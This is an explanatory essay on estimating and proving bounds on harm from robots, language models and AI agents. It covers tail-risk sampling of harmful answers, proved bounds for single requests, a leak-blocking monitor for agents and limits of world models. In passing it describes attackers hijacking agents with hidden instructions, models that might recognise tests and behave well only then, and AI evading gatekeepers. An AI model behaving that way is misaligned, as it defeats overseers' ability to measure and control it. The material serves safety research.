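*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list in December 2025, questions the assumption of a 100-car fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year estimate, but a fleet of that size is close to ordinary use, and the public would bear the risk the test was meant to measure. The software would also have to stay the same for 14 years, or at least not get worse.

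### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the testing method, not the chance that any one tester's limit is high enough. If many testers each tested a system and calculated an upper limit in this way, at least 95% of them would get a limit at or above the true risk. Kalra and Paddock make the same distinction, and note that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, the same cars would need only 64 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million.

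A confidence limit can be wrong because of an unlucky sample of trials, but it requires only that the trials be independent and run under the same conditions as later use. A sound bound avoids that risk, but deriving one requires a description of the corridors, brakes and people.

Repeating a test until the system passes undermines the test's confidence level. Suppose a robot collides on average once in 1,000 deliveries. It has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 deliveries without a collision and so appearing to meet a limit of one in 1,000. If a developer runs the test up to 20 times, making trivial changes between runs, the robot has a 64% chance of passing at least once. A regulator therefore needs to know about the failed tests as well as the successful one.

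### Rare answers from language models

A language model builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each token at random from a probability distribution. The same request can therefore get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The risk in use depends on both the requests the model receives and the answers it happens to give.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured the second kind of chance. They sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models that developers had trained to refuse such requests, and used another model to judge the answers. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of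 the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Rare harmful answers matter when many people use a model. If a model gets a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a harmful answer, it gives one harmful answer a day on average.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers per request. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, then correct for the change. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer once in 100 tries and the original gives it once in 100,000. The tester then counts each appearance of that answer from the unsafe version as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting and could estimate a risk of about one in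 10,000 from 500 answers. An event that rare has only a 5% chance of appearing in 500 ordinary answers.

The estimate is correct on average, but it is not an upper limit on the risk. If the original model can cause harm in a way that the unsafe version seldom does, most runs of the test will miss it and underestimate the risk.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The rare event was harmless: a small model with one, two or four layers picks a particular token as the most probable next one. Methods that search for inputs leading to this token often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. An older method that works on the model's internal activations avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats parts of the activations as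 independent when they may not be.

Parulekar and Liu instead split the rare event into stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, and a program can estimate chances of one in ten from modest samples. If overestimates and underestimates count equally, their method was more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal in the two-layer model. A hospital deciding whether to trust a model would have good reason to count underestimates as much worse, and the older method can then be the better one because it usually overestimates the risk.

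### Proved bounds for a single request

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) seek guaranteed bounds, rather than estimates, on the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to one fixed request. Answers can be up to 128 tokens long. Any person or program can judge whether an answer is harmful, but most of their experiments use a list of words. For a request about how to make an explosive, for example, an answer counts as harmful if it names any of three chemicals.

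This judge is easy to compute but crude. It would miss dangerous instructions that avoid the listed words, and it would flag as harmful an answer that mentions one of them in a warning. Once an answer counts as harmful, it continues to count as harmful even if the model later retracts it.

The paper calculates two kinds of bound. One comes from counting and uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a 1934 method that also works when some answers are harmful. It gives a lower and an upper limit with 95% confidence. Because it divides the remaining 5% between the two ends, its upper limit after *n* harmless answers is about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

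The other bound is new and involves no sampling error. All possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. A program explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true risk is at least this sum, since unexplored branches can only add to it.

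The program uses the model's internal activations to guide its search. It compares 64 harmful answers with 64 harmless ones to find a direction associated with harm, then gives priority to branches that are probable and close to that direction. A poor choice of direction makes the search less productive but cannot make the result false.

The method therefore proves lower bounds. For safety, the more useful number is the upper limit, which in this paper comes only from counting. The results below are for the most random setting tested (a temperature of 1), with the model choosing among the ten most probable tokens at each step:

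| Model | Subject of the request | Harmful answers in the sample | Proved lower bound | Lower limit from counting | Upper limit from counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosive, for peaceful use | 0% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosive, for a bomb | 0% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hacking Wi-Fi | 0% | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Robbing a bank | 0% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0% | 10.2% |
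| Llama 3.1 8B | Explosive, for a bomb | 0% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Robbing a bank | 8.6% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hacking Wi-Fi | 4.7% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.6% | 16.1% |

For Phi-4, the two methods together establish only that the risk lies between about two in 100 trillion and one in four. The upper limits are so high because each method could generate only 1,000 tokens, which kept the samples tiny. A limit of 26.4% corresponds to 12 harmless answers. Across all settings, the upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%.

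The proved bounds can also be far from the true probability. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked about robbing a bank, simple counting quickly found harmful answers and gave a lower bound almost six million times higher than the proved one. The search works better when harmful answers are too rare for counting to find. For instance, it found that Phi-4 occasionally begins its answer with the unusual token "IAA" and then names the chemicals.

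Suppose a developer sets a limit of one in a million per request. The highest lower bound in the paper, 1.34 in a million for Llama 3.2 3B on a request about robbing a bank at a less random setting, proves that the model exceeds this limit. None of the upper limits is nearly low enough to show that a model stays within it. With the same confidence interval, that would take 3.7 million harmless answers and no harmful ones, or about 300 million tokens if the answers were as long as Phi-4's. In principle, the tree could also give a sound upper bound if the program added up the probabilities of harmless answers until almost no probability was left, but there are usually far too many such answers.

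Each experiment took about an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip, including all its settings. The method needs the model's token probabilities and internal activations, which companies often keep private. The result applies only to the exact request tested, and Nazeri and colleagues leave collections of requests to future work.

### An upper bound for an agent's next action

An AI agent that reads files and sends emails can do harm through a series of steps that are each ordinary on their own. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the probability that the agent's next action breaks a security policy. In most of their tests, the violation is sending sensitive data to an outsider. A monitor calculates the bound before each such action and blocks it if the bound is too high.

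Nobody knows for certain which files are sensitive. A classifier might give one file a 0.9 probability of being sensitive and another 0.2, and a program that removes private details might fail 10% of the time. In the paper's example, the agent runs this program on the first file, joins the output to the second file, and emails the result to a supplier. The email is sensitive if the second file is sensitive, or if the first file is sensitive and the program failed.

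If these events are independent, the first file leaks with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the second file included, the probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2%. But the cleaning program might fail on the kind of data that the first file contains. In the worst case, every failure happens when that file is sensitive, so it leaks with probability 0.1. If those failures also never coincide with the second file being sensitive, the total is 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%. A monitor that blocks actions at 30% would stop the email if it used the worst-case figure, but allow it if it assumed independence.

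Solko-Breslin and colleagues find the worst case with an optimisation program that searches over every way the events could be related. The exact version covers every combination of true and false facts, which means over a billion combinations for 30 facts. Their faster version uses only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, or 465 numbers for 30 facts. It drops some of the conditions that real probabilities must satisfy, so its maximum can be too high but never too low.

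The monitor also avoids the problem in the example of the marksman and the two skiers. Suppose two messages have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing company secrets, and the limit is 0.5. A monitor that checks each message separately would allow both. Yet the probability that at least one contains a secret is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.7 if they are not.

The tests used 197 recorded runs of command-line agents, 377 runs of agents that use other tools, and six problems about leaks in cryptographic software. The comparison of the fast bound with the exact one excluded agent runs with more than 12 facts and rules. At all three limits tried (20%, 50% and 80%), the monitor blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were over the limit. A simulation that assumed independence missed 30%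 to 40% of the risky command-line actions.

Computing the bound took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for the agent runs, which is fast enough to use while an agent works. An older method took one to seven seconds on those runs, but it was faster on the cryptographic problems.

The perfect blocking record is unsurprising, because the paper counts an action as a violation if its worst-case risk is too high, and a sound upper bound never misses such a case. The bound was also rarely too cautious, which is more informative. For the agent runs, the paper generated the probabilities of sensitive files and failed cleaning at random, so the experiments don't show how often a real agent would have leaked real data.

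In practice, a company would have to measure those probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest running each tool on labelled examples and calculating a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its failure rate. The final bound is only as reliable as those tests. If it combines ten tools with separate 95% limits, the chance that every limit is at least as high as the tool's true failure rate could be as low as 50%.

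The method also needs rules for what each tool does to data. These are easy to write for a command that copies a file, but much harder for a script that the agent has just written. On long runs, the bound can rise to 100%. If an agent combines 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the bound is 100% because, in the worst case, exactly one of them is always sensitive. The monitor must then block the action whatever the limit, even though the risk would be 63% if the files were independent.

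### When use differs from the tests

Butler and Finelli remarked that a program is, strictly speaking, either correct or incorrect, and that its failures look random only because its inputs do. The same program's failure rate therefore depends on who uses it and how.

A small mismatch between testing and use can leave a low limit on the probability of harm unsupported. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's requests are of a kind absent from the tests, and the testers know nothing about its answers to them. Even if the testers have seen a billion harmless answers to other requests, the overall risk could be as high as 0.1%. To support a limit of one in a million, they would have to show that at most one request in a million is unlike those they tested.

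Users who look for failures produce such a mismatch on purpose. Someone who makes the same request 10,000 times, with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer each time, has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Rewording the request can produce one sooner. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent changes of wording can shift the risk by several orders of magnitude, so they regard the risk measured for a single wording as a poor guide to risk in use.

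Testers can respond by searching for the worst requests, as attackers would. This finds failures that random sampling would miss, but it doesn't by itself give the overall risk. If testers discover a request that gets a harmful answer half the time, its contribution to the overall risk depends on how often people send it, which may change suddenly if somebody publishes it. Angell and colleagues instead use the highest risks in a sample of requests to predict the average and worst risks among untested requests. Their predictions were accurate, but their method also assumes that future requests resemble the sample.

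A bound on the probability of harm from a single request does not depend on how often people send that request. It applies equally to attackers and other users, and can be used to calculate a limit for repeated attempts. It is also relevant to the concern that a model might recognise a test and behave well only until the test ends. A model can respond only to its input, so it cannot distinguish a test from real use if it receives exactly the same text in both, including any hidden instructions and earlier conversation. But testers cannot write out in advance every conversation that people will have with a model, or every web page that an agent will read.

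Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor goes further because it examines what the agent is about to do. The bound holds even if an attacker has taken control of the agent with hidden instructions, as long as the tools fail no more often than the company assumed. That condition is hard to guarantee, because an attacker who can write a document may be able to write one that the classifier misjudges. The paper assumes that tools either receive only trusted inputs or can withstand such attacks, and leaves it to others to check this assumption.

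Developers can also keep counting harmful responses after release, when the requests are real. A popular model answers three million requests very quickly. If a reliable judge finds no harm in those answers, they support a limit of one in a million on the probability of harm. The limit applies to the requests people have been sending, and the developer learns of any harm only after it has happened. Each new version of the model needs a new count.

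## Whether a numerical bound means anything in an open-ended environment

A sound bound on harm is only as good as its world model, and a hospital ward or a chatbot open to the public will sooner or later produce something that no modeller thought of. Some advocates of proof think modellers can close this gap. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro hold that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". They say people could then demand a safety proof for every action an AI recommends, even if nobody understands how the AI works. Both also helped write the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, which is more cautious about how accurate such models can be.

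### Missing rules and missing data

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that nobody will be able to build such models soon. A proof applies to a system of symbols with complete rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules. Even with them, a verifier would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can collect.

Dickson's first example is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

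Biology is much harder to model. The 2024 paper describes a hypothetical AI that checks genetic sequences before a machine makes them, and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound. Dickson thinks that predicting the effect of a new virus would take a physical simulation of a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed for such a simulation are also missing. By 2024, Google's scientists had spent several years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

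A bound on misinformation from a chatbot would need a model of society. The person who receives an answer may post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller does not know whose minds to include. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library and gave feedback on the 2024 paper, makes similar objections in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that requiring a proof that a piece of DNA is safe for humans means asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", when biologists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Even a small language model also has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact ones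 would simplify the proof, but the conclusions would not apply to the real model.

Some of this is overstated, because a proof does not always need a simulation, as Omohundro pointed out in reply to Dickson. Conservation of energy limits how far a pendulum can swing, and nobody has to calculate its path to prove that limit. Supermartingale certificates work the same way, but nobody knows of a comparable method for viruses.

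The 2024 paper also makes a much easier proposal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This mostly requires comparing sequences with a list and needs no model of the human body. One commenter on Dickson's essay complained that it ignored such narrow proposals. The complaint is fair, but the paper makes the broad proposal too. A list gives no protection against unlisted pathogens, and new dangers are the main worry in an open-ended environment.

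### What the advocates reply

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method rests on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also make the stronger claim that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method either.

The stronger claim is doubtful, because some precautions require very little knowledge. A light, slow, padded robot will seldom injure anyone, whatever people in the corridor do. Relying on this still means assuming how hard a blow people can withstand, but it assumes much less than a model that predicts where they will walk. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody then has to show that the model matches reality, and would prefer engineers to spend the time listing what could go wrong and why. A written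 assumption is also only useful if someone can check it, which is possible for a claim about walking speed but not for a neural network trained to simulate a hospital.

They also reply that in many of the worst scenarios, an AI takes control by making complicated plans that reliably work. Such an AI would have to predict the world well, so if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

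This argument doesn't account for the different knowledge that attack and defence require. An AI might understand one weakness in a power grid very well, whereas a bound on harm has to cover every weakness. The AI's knowledge might also be spread through billions of parameters in a form that no verifier can use. And an AI can do great harm by accident because its model of the world is bad. The argument does show that the world is not too chaotic for anyone to predict, but not that people could have a readable and complete model before they need one.

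Omohundro also defended engineering models with the example of the world's five million bridges. People cross them with confidence because engineers have precise rules and know when they apply, and software could check that an AI's design for a new bridge follows those rules. This is a good argument for proofs about bridges, because engineers can choose the materials, restrict the traffic and learn from a long record of collapses. But a hospital cannot restrict its visitors in the same way, and a general-purpose AI has no comparable record.

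### A model that errs once in 10,000 steps

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to contain errors, and a footnote in their paper shows how to allow for them. Suppose that a proof covers *n* steps and that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the probability of error at each step, ε, is 0.0001 and the proof covers 10,000 steps, the assurance that no error occurs is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A robot that takes one step per second completes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. To raise the assurance to 99.9% over the same period, ε would have to be about 0.0000001, or one error in ten million steps, which would take the robot about four months of continuous work.

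The robot will not do harm in all of the other 63% of cases, because most errors in a model are harmless. For example, a visitor who walks faster than the model allows will usually still miss the robot. But the proof doesn't cover cases where the model is wrong, so anyone who claims a risk below 63% needs other evidence about what happens in them.

The formula also assumes that the chance of an error stays at or below ε after any number of steps without one. If we know only that each step, considered alone, has an error probability of 0.0001, the assurance could be anything from 0 to 99.99%. It is 0 if every run contains exactly one error, at an unpredictable step, and 99.99% if one run in 10,000 has an error at every step and the rest have none. A hospital would therefore have to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

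### An argument that is wrong once in 1,000 times

A model can also be wrong from the start. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

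Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a billion, but the argument behind that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of harm is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, so the total risk is about 10,000 times the developer's figure. The total would be about the same if the developer had claimed that harm was impossible, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possible flaw.

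A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle accelerator in the United States, which put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

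The analysis was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discovered this in 2005, five years after the accelerator started running. Their corrected figure was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the analysis's conclusion held despite the flaw.

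For ordinary risks, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the report says, but when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. The 1 in 100 is a more serious difficulty because, as Ord and colleagues admit, people usually have very little idea how probable harm is if the argument fails.

For a robot, designers can at least influence the chance of harm when the safety argument is flawed. If padding and low speed reduced that chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the total risk would fall to about one in ten million. A second, fully independent argument for the same bound would reduce the risk even more, because both arguments would fail together only one time in a million. Even with the original 1 in 100 chance of harm, the total would then be about one in 90 million. Two proofs based on the same floor plan would not give this reduction,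 because an error in the plan could undermine both. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way, giving three successive reasons why any black holes the collider made would be harmless.

A possible flaw in the argument matters much less when the claimed risk is not extremely small. The delivery robot's detour has a calculated collision risk of 0.00011 per task, and the same allowance for a flaw raises it only to 0.00012, still well within the hospital's limit of 0.0005. Tiny figures, such as aviation's one in a billion, are the most doubtful, and they are the ones people would most like to have for powerful AI.

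### When nobody can justify a probability

Both calculations need a probability that the model or the argument is wrong, and sometimes nobody can justify one, a situation called Knightian uncertainty. For example, a hospital has no records from which to estimate how often someone will try to trick its new robot into blocking a fire exit.

One response is to choose a probability anyway. Suppose a new ward will house either patients who can step aside, which gives a collision risk of 0.0001 per crossing, or patients who cannot, which gives 0.01. With a limit of 0.001, the robot passes if the modeller assigns a probability of at least 91% to the patients being able to step aside. If nobody knows who will be admitted, 91% is no easier to defend than 50%, but the robot would pass at 91% and fail at 50%.

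With a set of probabilities, the modeller includes both possibilities and the verifier reports the higher risk, 0.01. The robot fails the check, and anyone who reads the model can see why. But the method still depends on what the modeller knows. If the modeller can't rule out any probability, the set runs from 0 to 1 and the verifier reports an upper limit of 1, which is sound but useless.

For human behaviour, the set can include everything people might do below a top speed, as in Mitsch and colleagues' proof about moving obstacles. A running child can exceed that speed, but an engineer can add the probability of such exceptions to the bound. If the verifier proves that the risk is at most 0.0002 while people behave as the model allows, and they behave otherwise in at most 0.0001 of crossings, the total risk is at most 0.0003. The 0.0001 has to come from observing real people.

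### Accurate predictions and safe plans

Many researchers now train world models on data instead of writing them by hand. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) draws on 163 works to survey the safety of such models. It concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a model is safe, because predictions affect the world only through the decisions a system bases on them.

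Planning can make a rare error common. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 routes, each with a true collision risk of 1%. Its model is right about 99 of them but predicts zero risk for the last. On average, the model is wrong by only 0.01 percentage points. But a robot that always takes the route with the lowest predicted risk will take the misjudged route every time and calculate its collision risk as zero. If that route's true risk were 50%, the model's average error would still be only 0.5 percentage points.

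Wang and colleagues trace errors through six stages, from the data a system observes to the feedback that updates it. In their example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. Its memory loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. A test of the model's average accuracy could miss this failure. Weaknesses also vary by type of model. A model that compresses its observations may discard a hazard that rarely affects its task, and one that generates realistic video may still get the physics wrong.

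The survey is also relevant to guardrails that use one AI to check another. Wang and colleagues note that a simulated evaluation is good evidence only if the evaluator is independent enough of the system it evaluates. If both learned from the same data, both may overlook the same patient on crutches.

### Restricted surroundings, monitors and backups

The simplest remedy is to make the environment less open. A hospital could run the robot only at night, in corridors closed to visitors. Most events the model omits could then not happen. This can make a bound credible, but only under those conditions, and the robot becomes much less useful.

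Shorter proofs also help. With an error probability of 0.0001 per step, a proof that covers ten steps gives 99.9% assurance. But a thousand such proofs in a row cover 10,000 steps, and their combined assurance is again 37%. Relying on short proofs therefore requires a way to detect, between proofs, that the model has stopped fitting.

That is the job of a run-time monitor. Ammann describes systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller must together meet the specification. Suppose the monitor detects 99% of the model's errors in time, and the backup then stops the robot safely in 99% of those cases. About 2% of errors get through, so the chance of an unhandled error falls from 0.0001 to about 0.000002 per step. If the robot resumes work after each safe stop, the assurance over 10,000 steps rises from 37% to about 98%. To reach 99.9%, the monitor and backup together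 would have to handle 99.9% of the errors.

This is a large improvement for a fairly simple device. But the 99% figures also need evidence, and the monitor may well miss the same errors as the main model. A slippery patch of floor, for example, looks normal until the robot brakes. The backup also needs a safe action that works when the model is wrong. A delivery robot can usually stop, and a chatbot can decline to answer, but nobody can take back dangerous instructions once a user has copied them. Run-time protection is therefore most useful where harm develops slowly enough for a person or another system to interrupt it.

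### What the theorem on rulebooks rules out

A theorem published in November 2026 describes a limit that would remain even if the world model were perfect. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI and decides whether to run it. There are three possible requirements:

- the program never performs a forbidden action;
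- its published output is the same whichever of two secrets it was given;
- it eventually answers every request.

The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict must have finite evidence that a machine can check. The programs can perform any computation and have no time limit. Pérez-Acle proves that under these conditions, no pair of rulebooks sorts all programs correctly for any of the three requirements.

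A rulebook can identify every program that breaks the ban on an action, because a record of the program taking that action is the evidence. But no rulebook can cover all the safe programs and only those. For the requirements about secrets and answers, no rulebook can exactly identify either the permitted programs or the forbidden ones.

The proof for the ban uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Any computation that might run forever can be built into a program that performs the computation and then, if it finishes, takes the forbidden action. This program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. A complete rulebook for safe programs would therefore identify every computation that never ends, which Turing's result rules out. In one example, a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes,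 and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. When Pérez-Acle wrote, it was still unknown whether such a number exists.

A gatekeeper can still admit only programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some safe ones. The checker for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, already works this way. A monitor can also block the forbidden action when a program attempts it. A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, but a checker that is always right must sometimes do about as much work as running the program for the whole period. Otherwise, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

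Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But an AI trying to get past a gatekeeper would not write programs at random, which is a good reason to reject any program that lacks a proof.

The theorem gives no probability of harm, but it does not rule out a bound on one. A verifier may prove that the risk of some systems is at most 0.0005 and return no result for others. Omohundro had already made this point to people who cite Turing's result against formal proof, replying that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary software if they design their own to be verifiable.

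### Proofs that nobody can read

Until recently, the work of finding proofs seemed a major obstacle to guaranteed safety. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, using several independent checkers, two of which come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

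No human could read so much code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have rewritten its small central checker in several languages, and the versions are unlikely to share a bug. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments as a remedy, and here the independence is credible.

The result supports a point Tegmark stressed in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, that checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Tegmark also described a small experiment that partly addresses the complaint that neural networks are unreadable. A network learned to add binary numbers, another program extracted the method as ordinary code, and a verifier proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. However, addition is a very simple skill, and the proof is about the extracted code, not the original network.

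But a checked proof is useful only if it proves the relevant statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the verifiers also confirmed that the proved statement matched the original hypothesis and that the proof relied on no additional unproven assumptions. They could confirm the match because mathematicians have agreed for generations on what the hypothesis means. There is no such agreement on what counts as a robot harming a patient. A proof about the robot would also need many assumptions about patients, floors and brakes, and Lean's checkers cannot establish whether those assumptions are true.

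Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into bad theory, a bad model and bad calculation. Machine checking nearly eliminates bad calculation. If calculation accounted for half of the one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, machine checking would cut the developer's real risk from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000, and the remaining risk would depend on the theory and the model. In 2024 Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help as much with models and data. The most spectacular progress since then has been in proofs. AI may well learn to write good world models too. Ammann hopes it will also help people audit them by finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples, but somebody would still have to compare the model with the ward.

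### What developers offer instead

In practice, developers of general-purpose AI rely on a mix of rules, training and tests. Pérez-Acle describes how they train models with human feedback and constitutions, which are written principles for a model's behaviour, and notes that this improves behaviour on the tasks used for training and evaluation. Some developers also have a trusted model review a less trusted model's code before it runs. The evidence that this works is empirical and does not cover every program.

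Companies have also set thresholds for risk, but these do not have to be probabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stricter safeguards as models reached more dangerous levels of capability. A company can act on such a threshold even when nobody knows the probability of harm, but the threshold does not bound the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

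The sound bounds that researchers have published for language models and agents cover only a single request or an agent's next action, or they depend, like LawZero's, on quantities that nobody can yet calculate. None gives a sound upper limit on the harm that a general-purpose model will do once the public can use it.

If a company published such a limit, outsiders would have trouble checking that it applied to the product. Dickson observes that someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the system is the one the proof covers. Ammann lists the same problem among the programme's open questions and suggests that cryptographic methods might help. Without them, a regulator would need to inspect the company's hardware and software repeatedly.

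Tegmark proposes a law against releasing artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, and compares it with the rules for medicines, whose makers must say how many people will suffer side effects. Drug companies get those figures from trials, not from the laws of physics, and the figures have statistical limits like those a chatbot's developer could calculate by counting harmful answers. A law modelled on the rules for medicines would therefore accept much weaker evidence than the proofs Tegmark and Omohundro want, and a company could comply with it now for the harms it can count.
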